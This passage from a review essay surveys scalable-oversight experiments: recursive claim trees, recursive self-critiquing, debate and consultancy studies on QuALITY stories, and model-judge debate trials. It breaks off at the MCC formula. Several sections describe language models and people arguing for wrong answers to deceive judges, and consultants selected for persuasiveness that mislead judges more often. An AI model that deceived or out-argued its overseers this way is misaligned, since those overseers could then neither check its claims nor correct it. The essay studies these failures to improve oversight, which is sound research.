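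Voting can help. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, they get each step right 97.2% of the time and all five steps right 87% of the time. With five people per step, they get all five steps right 96% of the time. These calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. If they share a systematic error, adding voters does not correct it. Ought found signs of a shared error: the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Using the average would have let more false claims through, which is one reason the low percentiles did better.

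### What the judges missed

To find out why judges went wrong, Ought looked at the trees using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. With these settings, nine false claims were accepted and 12 true ones were rejected.

Eight of the nine false positives had missing evidence that judges overlooked, and eight had a step that was too complex, so most trees had both problems. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its political reception and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The judges missed this gap, and the rebutter couldn't point it out because rebuttals could only be quotes from the review.

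Quotes could also mislead when judges saw them out of context. One expert used quotes calling a film's characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats" to support the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had graduated from college. But the relevant details could be scattered across a review of some 5,000 characters, and the rebutter had only 200 characters. According to Ought, a judge who sees only the quote might think the claim more than 60% likely, while a judge who has read the review would put it below 10%. Asking more people to judge the same quote would not supply the missing context.

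For six of the 12 rejected true claims, by contrast, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree. One reviewer, for example, showed approval of a film through a long description of its heroine's miserable day, without calling the film good in any single sentence. In five cases it was unclear whether the claim was true. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

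Ought expected deeper trees to help with indirect evidence. It also wanted to let rebutters make their own claims, with supporting quotes and further rebuttals beneath them. It had not tested either change when it published these results, and Wei Dai, commenting later under Evans's post, could find no further update. The claims may also have been unusually well suited to the method. The Ought employees who wrote them knew the purpose of the experiment, built the supporting trees themselves, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best.

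### Judging the judgements

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) started from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They reasoned that checking a critique should likewise be easier than writing one, and that checking that check should be easier still. For example, a critic of a long mathematical proof has to search for the doubtful step, but someone judging the critique can go straight to it.

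The chain begins with two people who answer the same question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads and assesses both answers, then gives their own. A second-level critic reads the question, both answers and two of these critiques, then also gives an answer. A third-level critic reads all of this plus two second-level critiques. Nobody has to defend an assigned side, and a critic at any level can reject all the earlier answers and critiques and choose another answer.

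An example in the participants' instructions shows how this can narrow a dispute. Two people answer a question about which of four options does not reflect the value of handing down traditional crafts, according to an article. One chooses the option about farm tools. The other chooses the option about making pottery for medicine, because the article mentions only household pottery. Two critics check the article and agree with the second person. The second-level critic then has to check little more than which kind of pottery the article mentions. This critic also notices a weak argument in one critique, but sees that it doesn't affect the answer.

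Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them five tasks with 64 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks were English reading from a Chinese university test, mathematics and Chinese reading at national college entrance exam level, and figure puzzles and general reasoning from the civil service exam. Participants could not use outside references and had a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question. The researchers randomly assigned them to different levels, so the higher-level critics were no more expert than the people whose work they judged. Each cell below gives accuracy, average time in minutes and average confidence on a five-point scale.

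| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%; 18.4; 3.1 | 58.1%; 17.0; 3.3 | 60.9%; 15.8; 3.5 | 67.2%; 14.2; 3.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3%; 14.6; 3.2 | 82.5%; 14.6; 3.9 | 90.6%; 15.5; 4.0 | 93.8%; 14.1; 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%; 17.8; 3.8 | 78.7%; 13.9; 4.0 | 84.4%; 10.3; 4.1 | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0%; 16.7; 3.9 | 75.0%; 16.0; 4.2 | 79.7%; 15.0; 4.3 | – |
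| General reasoning | 69.7%; 16.3; 3.8 | 84.4%; 15.5; 4.0 | 85.9%; 12.6; 4.0 | – |

Accuracy rose with each level in every task. Higher-level critics usually took less time even though they had more to read, and they were generally more confident. Their confidence ratings don't correspond to probabilities, so the ratings can't be used to measure how well calibrated the critics were.

### How much comes from pooling opinions

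A second-level critic can draw on two answers and two critiques, so the critic might do better than someone working alone even if judging critiques had no advantage of its own. A vote among five people usually beats one person for the same reason. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each critique with a majority vote that took about the same amount of work. A second-level critique takes five pieces of work, including the critique itself, so they compared it with a vote among five independent answers and with a vote among first-level critiques that took the same total effort.

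Second-level critiques beat the vote among answers by between 1.6 and 8.8 percentage points. Against the vote among critiques, their advantage shrinks:

| Task | One critique | Vote among critiques | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
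| General reasoning | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

On average, a second-level critique is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a single critique but only 1.6 points more accurate than the vote. Pooling opinions could therefore explain about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 1.6 points amount to one question out of 64.

The third level did somewhat better. It takes seven pieces of work in total, which is also enough for a vote among three second-level critiques. Third-level critiques beat that vote by 4.2 points in English reading and 2.6 points in mathematics. These differences come to only two or three questions per task, and Wen and colleagues tested people at this level on only those two tasks.

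They also tried a "naive vote", which counts all the answers that a critic has seen. For a second-level critic, these are two original answers and two critiques. The critics were 3.1 to 9.4 points more accurate than the naive vote, which Wen and colleagues took as evidence that the critics contributed new insights. But the naive vote gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques, and in all five tasks it was less accurate than a single first-level critique. A second-level critic could have beaten it by copying one of the critiques, so this comparison is weak evidence that the critic added anything.

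Some of the gain seems to remain when effort is held equal, especially in mathematics, but it is much smaller than the rise in raw accuracy. A gain from pooling opinions would still be useful for oversight if AI systems could supply the earlier opinions and a person only had to give the last one.

### People judging AI critiques

Wen and colleagues tested that arrangement with the same participants on two harder tasks. One used the last two multiple-choice questions from college entrance mathematics exams, and the other reading questions from a test for English majors. Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and critiques, and people gave only the final judgement. The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The cells for people again give accuracy, minutes and confidence.

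| Task and model | Model's answers | People unaided | Critique of AI answers | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8%; 23.2; 2.2 | 53.1%; 22.9; 2.6 | 56.3%; 23.9; 3.2 | 54.7%; 16.6; 3.1 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8%; 23.2; 2.2 | 68.8%; 25.4; 3.4 | 70.3%; 21.3; 3.6 | 65.6%; 22.9; 3.5 |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4%; 22.4; 3.2 | 59.4%; 17.6; 3.8 | 67.2%; 18.1; 3.8 | 64.1%; 16.5; 3.8 |
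| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4%; 22.4; 3.2 | 67.2%; 16.6; 3.9 | 64.1%; 15.5; 3.9 | 71.9%; 16.9; 3.8 |

The models did better than unaided people in all four settings, but people who judged the models' answers did better than the models. This is promising for oversight because people improved on work they could not have matched alone. Most of the improvement came at the first level, where people critiqued AI answers and average accuracy over the four settings rose from 39% unaided to 62%. The average reached 64% at the second level and stayed there at the third, although accuracy fell in three settings and rose in one.

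People were more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging in ten of 12 comparisons, though Wen and colleagues described them as consistently more accurate. One exception was in English reading, where people judging the larger model's critiques were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the critiques themselves. The other was at the third level with the smaller model, where people scored slightly below the critiques they had read.

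The experiment did not compare these results with a majority vote among several answers from the same model, which might have done as well as the human critics. People always saw at least two AI answers, and whether the answers agree is itself useful information. The experiment therefore does not separate the critics' insight from the benefit of seeing more than one answer.

When the models acted as critics at every level, they mostly struggled to improve on their first answers, partly because they rarely recovered when both of the opinions they had to judge were wrong. Given two wrong answers, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right one 1.1% of the time, and it did hardly any better with two wrong critiques. Given one right and one wrong opinion, it was right 52% to 56% of the time at each level. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but they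 do show how a mistake can persist through a chain when each new critic chooses between opinions that share it.

### More small judgements or a later judgement

The experiments found different effects of depth partly because they gave their human judges different tasks. Ought's participants each had a small task and little context. Splitting an argument further meant more such tasks, and one wrong verdict could decide the result. Splitting is worthwhile only if it makes each judgement much easier. For example, if people judge a whole argument correctly 65% of the time, and splitting it means they must get five separate steps right, they need to be right about 92% of the time on each step to do equally well. Ought's steps were often still too complex to judge that accurately, even though its arguments were short.

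In the critique experiment, the last person could read everything and overrule everyone else, so earlier mistakes did not have to multiply. A simple model shows what happens instead. Let *a* be the accuracy at one level, *k* the chance that the next critic keeps a right answer, and *r* the chance that the critic corrects a wrong one. Accuracy at the next level is then

a′ = k·a + r·(1 − a).

If critics keep 95% of right answers and correct 30% of wrong ones, accuracy of 66% rises to 73% at the next level and 77% at the one after. It approaches 86% but never passes it, because at that point critics spoil as many answers as they fix. Extra levels can therefore eventually stop helping, even if the critics stay equally good. Accuracy can start to fall if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, or if the extra text makes critics more likely to spoil a right answer.

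A judge who rules on one leaf of a recursive debate is more like Ought's participants. The judge doesn't have to get every step right, since the debaters choose which one to dispute, but a quote or claim may mislead them if its context is missing. A judge who reads a whole exchange of rebuttals is more like a higher-level critic, except that one side is trying to mislead them. Wen and colleagues found that people can benefit from reading criticism of earlier criticism when all the critics are trying to find the right answer. They did not test how people would do if a skilled liar had written half of it.

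In both experiments, judges saw only short disputes. Ought's trees stopped at depth 2 and its rebuttals were quotes that nobody could reply to, so no tree contained a rebuttal of a rebuttal. Wen and colleagues used up to three levels of critique, on material that the judges could read in full. Neither experiment varied the number of rounds in a debate or let judges choose which branch to read.

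## Debates about a story the judge cannot read, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, four experiments used questions about short stories to test how well people judge disputes in which one side defends a wrong answer. In the first two, judges could look through the story, and arguments did not make them more accurate. In the other two, judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted, and they were much more accurate with debates than without them.

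### The stories and the questions

All four experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for language models. Most of its texts are science-fiction stories of up to 6,000 words. The question writers read each text in full, and earned bonuses for questions that people could answer after careful reading but not by skimming. To check this, five people tried each question with only 45 seconds to search the text and answer, while others took as long as they liked. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard, and careful readers correctly answered 89% of a sample of the hard ones.

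Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The careful readers also marked the wrong answer they found most tempting. The researchers who ran the debates mostly used that wrong answer and the right one.

### Arguments alongside the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes from the story. Writers did not see the opposing argument. For each judge who chose their answer, they earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

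The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw nothing else, some also saw both sides' quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote opened the story at that point. The researchers report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how they picked the wrong answer:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
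|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotes | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The quotes helped, but in all three groups, judges who also saw the arguments were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the quotes. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so this preference could not help judges find the right answer.

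Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after being misled. The time limit was a less likely cause, since accuracy barely changed in a pilot that varied the limit between 60 and 120 seconds.

The team tested the first explanation later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments, and judges had five minutes for each judgement. In one question, judges had to decide whether an alien ship is mainly concerned with delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, which is the right answer, or to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters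 would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. In the counter-argument, a writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

The 16 judges, chosen as the better half of a pilot group, answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition they saw only the quotes from each stage. They could also abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. When judges did choose an answer, they were right this often:

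| What the judge saw, and when abstaining paid | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes only, below 60% sure | 81% | 81% |
| Quotes and arguments, below 60% sure | 78% | 78% |
| Quotes only, below 75% sure | 82% | 83% |
| Quotes and arguments, below 75% sure | 82% | 83% |

None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. Careless writing does not seem to explain this, since the researchers rated the arguments and counter-arguments above seven out of ten on average and found that most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were meant to answer. They suspected that the questions were part of the problem, because some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible.

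### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let judges open the story. In 91% of their debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they were almost guessing. The 19 participants, 12 of whom were on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns with the judge. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The software highlighted these quotes to show that they matched the story word for word. The judge could ask questions, and in each turn gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In consultancies, the single expert had twice as much space, so a round could contain as much text as a round of debate.

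Verifying a quote shows only that the words are in the story, not that the debater has interpreted them fairly or that nothing elsewhere contradicts them. The bounty-hunter argument would pass the check. A judge who has the story can search it for bounty hunters, but one who sees only quotes needs the other debater to point out that there are none.

The researchers ran the experiment with people and with GPT-4 as the experts, always with human judges:

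| Setting | Number | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Human debates were also about a third shorter than human consultancies, and judges were better calibrated after them. Judges scored better on average than −1 only in human debates. A judge would score −1 by stopping at the start with confidence split evenly between the answers. In the other settings, judges usually picked the right answer, but penalties for length and confident mistakes brought their average score to −1 or lower.

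Consultancy was less accurate because judges had trouble with skilled liars. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and about 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. This may be why having an opponent did not help judges in the GPT-4 debates.

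The evidence for a difference between human debate and human consultancy is not very strong. The *p*-value was 0.04, and 0.049 after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also started running consultancies in June 2023, four months after the first debates, so the two settings had somewhat different participants.

### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), all the debaters were language models. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote arguments of up to 150 words at the same time. Software compared each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes. An earlier experiment, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had used similar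 labels.

The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The best debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, which also served as the strongest model judge:

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
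| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges who saw debates came close to the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues found for careful readers, although careful readers would probably do better on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues chose. The 28-point gain for people is approximate, because the unaided score comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

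Human judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and tended to be underconfident. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that many mistakes were not systematic errors that every judge shared. Some of the gain may have come from the debaters, because a debater who missed a vital quote in one debate might find it in another.

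### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made a debater more persuasive without training it. In the strongest version, the debater wrote 16 arguments for each turn. A second model, which could not see the story, estimated how likely each was to convince a judge, and the debater used the argument with the highest estimate. This procedure, called best-of-*N* sampling, does not use the answer key, so it could have favoured either good evidence or clever lies.

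The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each one Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from past games. Each debater had separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. If the rating for right answers is *d* points higher, the expected share of debates won by the right side when the debater faces a copy of itself is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The right side wins 64% of the time with a lead of 100 points and 76% of the time with a lead of 200. Making both sides more persuasive by the same amount would leave accuracy unchanged, but in the tournament, the more persuasive debaters had a larger lead when they defended the right answer. In debates between copies of the same model, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive models.

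In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness had the opposite effect. If *c* is the share of consultants with the right answer whom the judge believes, and *w* is the same share for consultants with the wrong answer, accuracy is

½(*c* + 1 − *w*).

Suppose more persuasive arguments raise the share of right answers the judge believes from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers the judge believes from 50% to 80%. The judge's accuracy then falls from 67.5% to 57.5%. In the experiment, consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and had more to gain from trying out deceptive arguments. In a debate, an opponent can answer a misleading quote with the passage it left out.

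Part of the decline in accuracy under consultancy may be due to a gullible judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing these experiments, Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a judge that was better calibrated and less inclined to agree. They then trained a smaller model to win debates before this judge. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to be more convincing brought no such improvement.

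The evidence is thinner for human judges. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker models, and accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy was similar for the two weaker models even though model judges had rated one much higher, so people and models are apparently persuaded by somewhat different things. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also found no strong link between debaters' ratings and the accuracy of its model judge. Its debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so they could not expose a misleading quote.

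*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a more recent study of one-sided persuasion, gives further reason to worry about consultancy. Language models argued for true or false claims in conversation with people. When people were not confident in their first answer, the models were as persuasive with falsehoods as with truths. Judges who have never seen the story are similarly unsure. Arguing for the truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people.

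### What caused the wrong verdicts

Both teams read the debates that judges had got wrong and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per debate. Dashes mark causes that a team did not list.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | |
| Missed or misread an argument or evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
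| Stopped too early | 33% | – |
| Misunderstood the question | 17% | – |
| **Debater with the right answer** | | |
| Used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| **Question** | | |
| Right answer hard to show with quotes | – | 26% |
| Right answer only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

The judges' mistakes look easier to prevent. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. Another 8% came right after the judge switched sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's new reasoning. Requiring one more round in these cases would be a simple fix. These percentages are based on only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so small differences between them mean little.

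The most common problem in both experiments was that the debater with the right answer failed to use a good quote. Both teams found this encouraging because better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters argued badly. This is hard to check, since a researcher would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

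Consultancies, by contrast, failed most often because the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and in 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. If a consultant says that nothing in the story supports the other answer, the judge cannot tell whether this is true.

### Questions from the judge, length and further rounds

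Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round of a debate or only read a fixed transcript. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. Perhaps the debaters had already found the important disagreements, or did not make good use of the judge's questions.

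Longer arguments did not change judges' accuracy much either. One preliminary experiment used arguments of 80 to 110 words in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. Across all the preliminary experiments and the main test, human accuracy with fixed transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. Still, over half of the judges who answered a survey found longer debates easier to judge.

Neither team assigned people to debates with different numbers of rounds, so these experiments do not show how accuracy changes as people read more rebuttals. Michael and colleagues' judges chose when to stop, and a judge who finds a question difficult may continue longer. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 44% of judges wanted more than three rounds. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker models became less accurate as debates continued.

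### Why the results changed

The later experiments differed from Parrish and colleagues' in several ways, and nobody tested each difference separately. Michael and colleagues suggest that longer debates, questions from the judge and hiding the story may explain the different results. Questions from the judge can't have been essential, because Khan and colleagues got the same accuracy without them. Lack of time doesn't explain the earlier results well, since the arguments still didn't help judges who were given five minutes in the second experiment.

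The debaters' skill probably mattered. Debate did no better than consultancy with GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but it did much better in Khan and colleagues', which used a newer version of GPT-4 and carefully selected arguments. However, the professional writers in Parrish and colleagues' experiment also produced good arguments, and they had a financial incentive to be convincing.

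Hiding the story from the judges seems more important. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could answer most questions by searching the story and reading the quotes, so the arguments added little. Judges who can't read the story start near 50% accuracy, so any informative argument or quote helps them.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had both sides' quotes. The later studies instead compared a full debate, including its quotes, with no help or with a single expert. Khan and colleagues also tested arguments and quotes separately with a model judge. It was considerably more accurate with quotes alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The earlier and later results are therefore more alike than the papers' titles suggest. In both, judges benefited from passages selected by opposing sides, and the arguments around those passages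 did not help or made judges less accurate.

### The objection from hidden information

The main objection to the positive results is that the debaters had read the story and the judge had not, so a debate could help simply by passing some of it on. The judge could understand any passage once a debater quoted it, so the experiments did not test the gap in reasoning skill that would also separate people from very capable AI.

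In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were less accurate after consultancies than after debates, even though consultancies revealed more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%). The amount of text revealed therefore can't fully explain debate's advantage. Who selects the passages also matters, because a debater cannot keep an inconvenient passage from the judge when an opponent can quote it.

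Judges may benefit more from an opponent's evidence than from their rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant has seen the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's benefit came from hearing both sides. Rebuttals might still matter more with stronger debaters, because double consultancy did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

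The experiments also depended on quotes that software could check. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Mathematical arguments and experimental results would need other kinds of checks. Some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition from thousands of cases, may be impossible to quote.

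These experiments left complex reasoning largely untested. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which all the careful readers had agreed, and their debates were at most 900 words long. A judge could read the whole debate, so there was no need to narrow the dispute to a single claim within a large argument. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but debaters have little opportunity to build such arguments when a few quotes can settle the question. Judges also had no strong beliefs about the stories to overcome.

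Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, pointed out that the team had tested the link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy only on QuALITY. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 study returned to human judges.

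## Whether further rebuttals help: trials with language-model judges

The story debates left open whether debate helps a judge who can see everything the debaters see, and whether letting the debaters keep replying helps. Researchers have mostly studied both questions with a weaker language model as the judge. Models are cheap enough to use on a large scale, and Kenton and colleagues ran them about five million times for their 2024 study.

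Developers may also end up using model judges. In a 2026 post about debate training, Kenton and colleagues point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for people to judge quickly. They expect each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. Experiments with model judges are direct evidence about that arrangement but weaker evidence about human judges, because a judge and debaters with similar designs and training data may share blind spots that a person would not have.

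### Judges with the same information as the debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models acted as judges.

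Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat unaided judging. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with unaided judging |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
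| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. With these two judges, debate had little or no advantage when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although the researchers thought training might teach debaters to use later rounds better.

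### One critique or a longer exchange

In the May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal measured what each part of a debate contributes. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. They then exchange two more rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither copy has to defend a position it has judged false.

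The researchers compared full debates with three shorter or one-sided versions. The judge saw only the solution, the solution with further speeches by the proposer, or the solution with the critic's first message. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems:

| Task, debater and judge | Solution only | Proposer's defence | First critique | Full debate |
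|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
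| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The scores are macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting everything. The F1 score for correct solutions is twice the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, divided by the sum of the number of correct solutions and the number of solutions the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejecting wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

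Removing the rebuttals changed the score by less than two points in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, the judge scored five points higher without them. In the three pairings from the original study where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message.

Debate beat consultancy in five rows but clearly beat the solution alone in only four. In all three mathematics rows, the proposer's defence made the judge do worse than with the solution alone. For gpt-oss on mathematics, adding the critic only brought the judge back to that level.

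A researcher commenting on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges accept more solutions in consultancies. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results by averaging accuracy on right solutions with accuracy on wrong ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen models on code was still about 14 points.

The same researcher objected that this was not adversarial debate, since the critic could simply agree. Rebuttals then have less chance to help, because a critic with no reason to mislead leaves less for the proposer to correct. But later rounds had not helped in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study either, where the experimenters assigned a debater to argue for the wrong answer.

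### What the critic has to add

In the original five pairings, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Debate made no difference in two pairings, where the judge could already do this about as well as the critic. In all five pairings, the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

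The judge must also check what the critic points out. Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem about building a tree of *n* nodes with a given total *s*. The total is found by counting the nodes in each node's subtree, including the node itself, and adding up the counts. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only ruled out totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5, the judge checked this case and rejected the program.

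In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection. The researchers reviewed a sample of this judge's correct verdicts on code and found that it had done its own checking in 82% of those from consultancies but only 31% of those from debates. The larger Qwen judge did so at least 94% of the time, with or without a critic.

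Even the larger Qwen judge may have depended heavily on the critic. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. A mistaken or dishonest critic can easily mislead a judge that follows it this closely.

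### Training with one, two or three turns

In their August 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues also varied the number of turns, comparing training with only Alice's solution to a mathematics problem, with Bob's critique added, and with a third turn in which Alice answers Bob. Bob received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution. He often conceded early in training that she was right, but rarely did so later.

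They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

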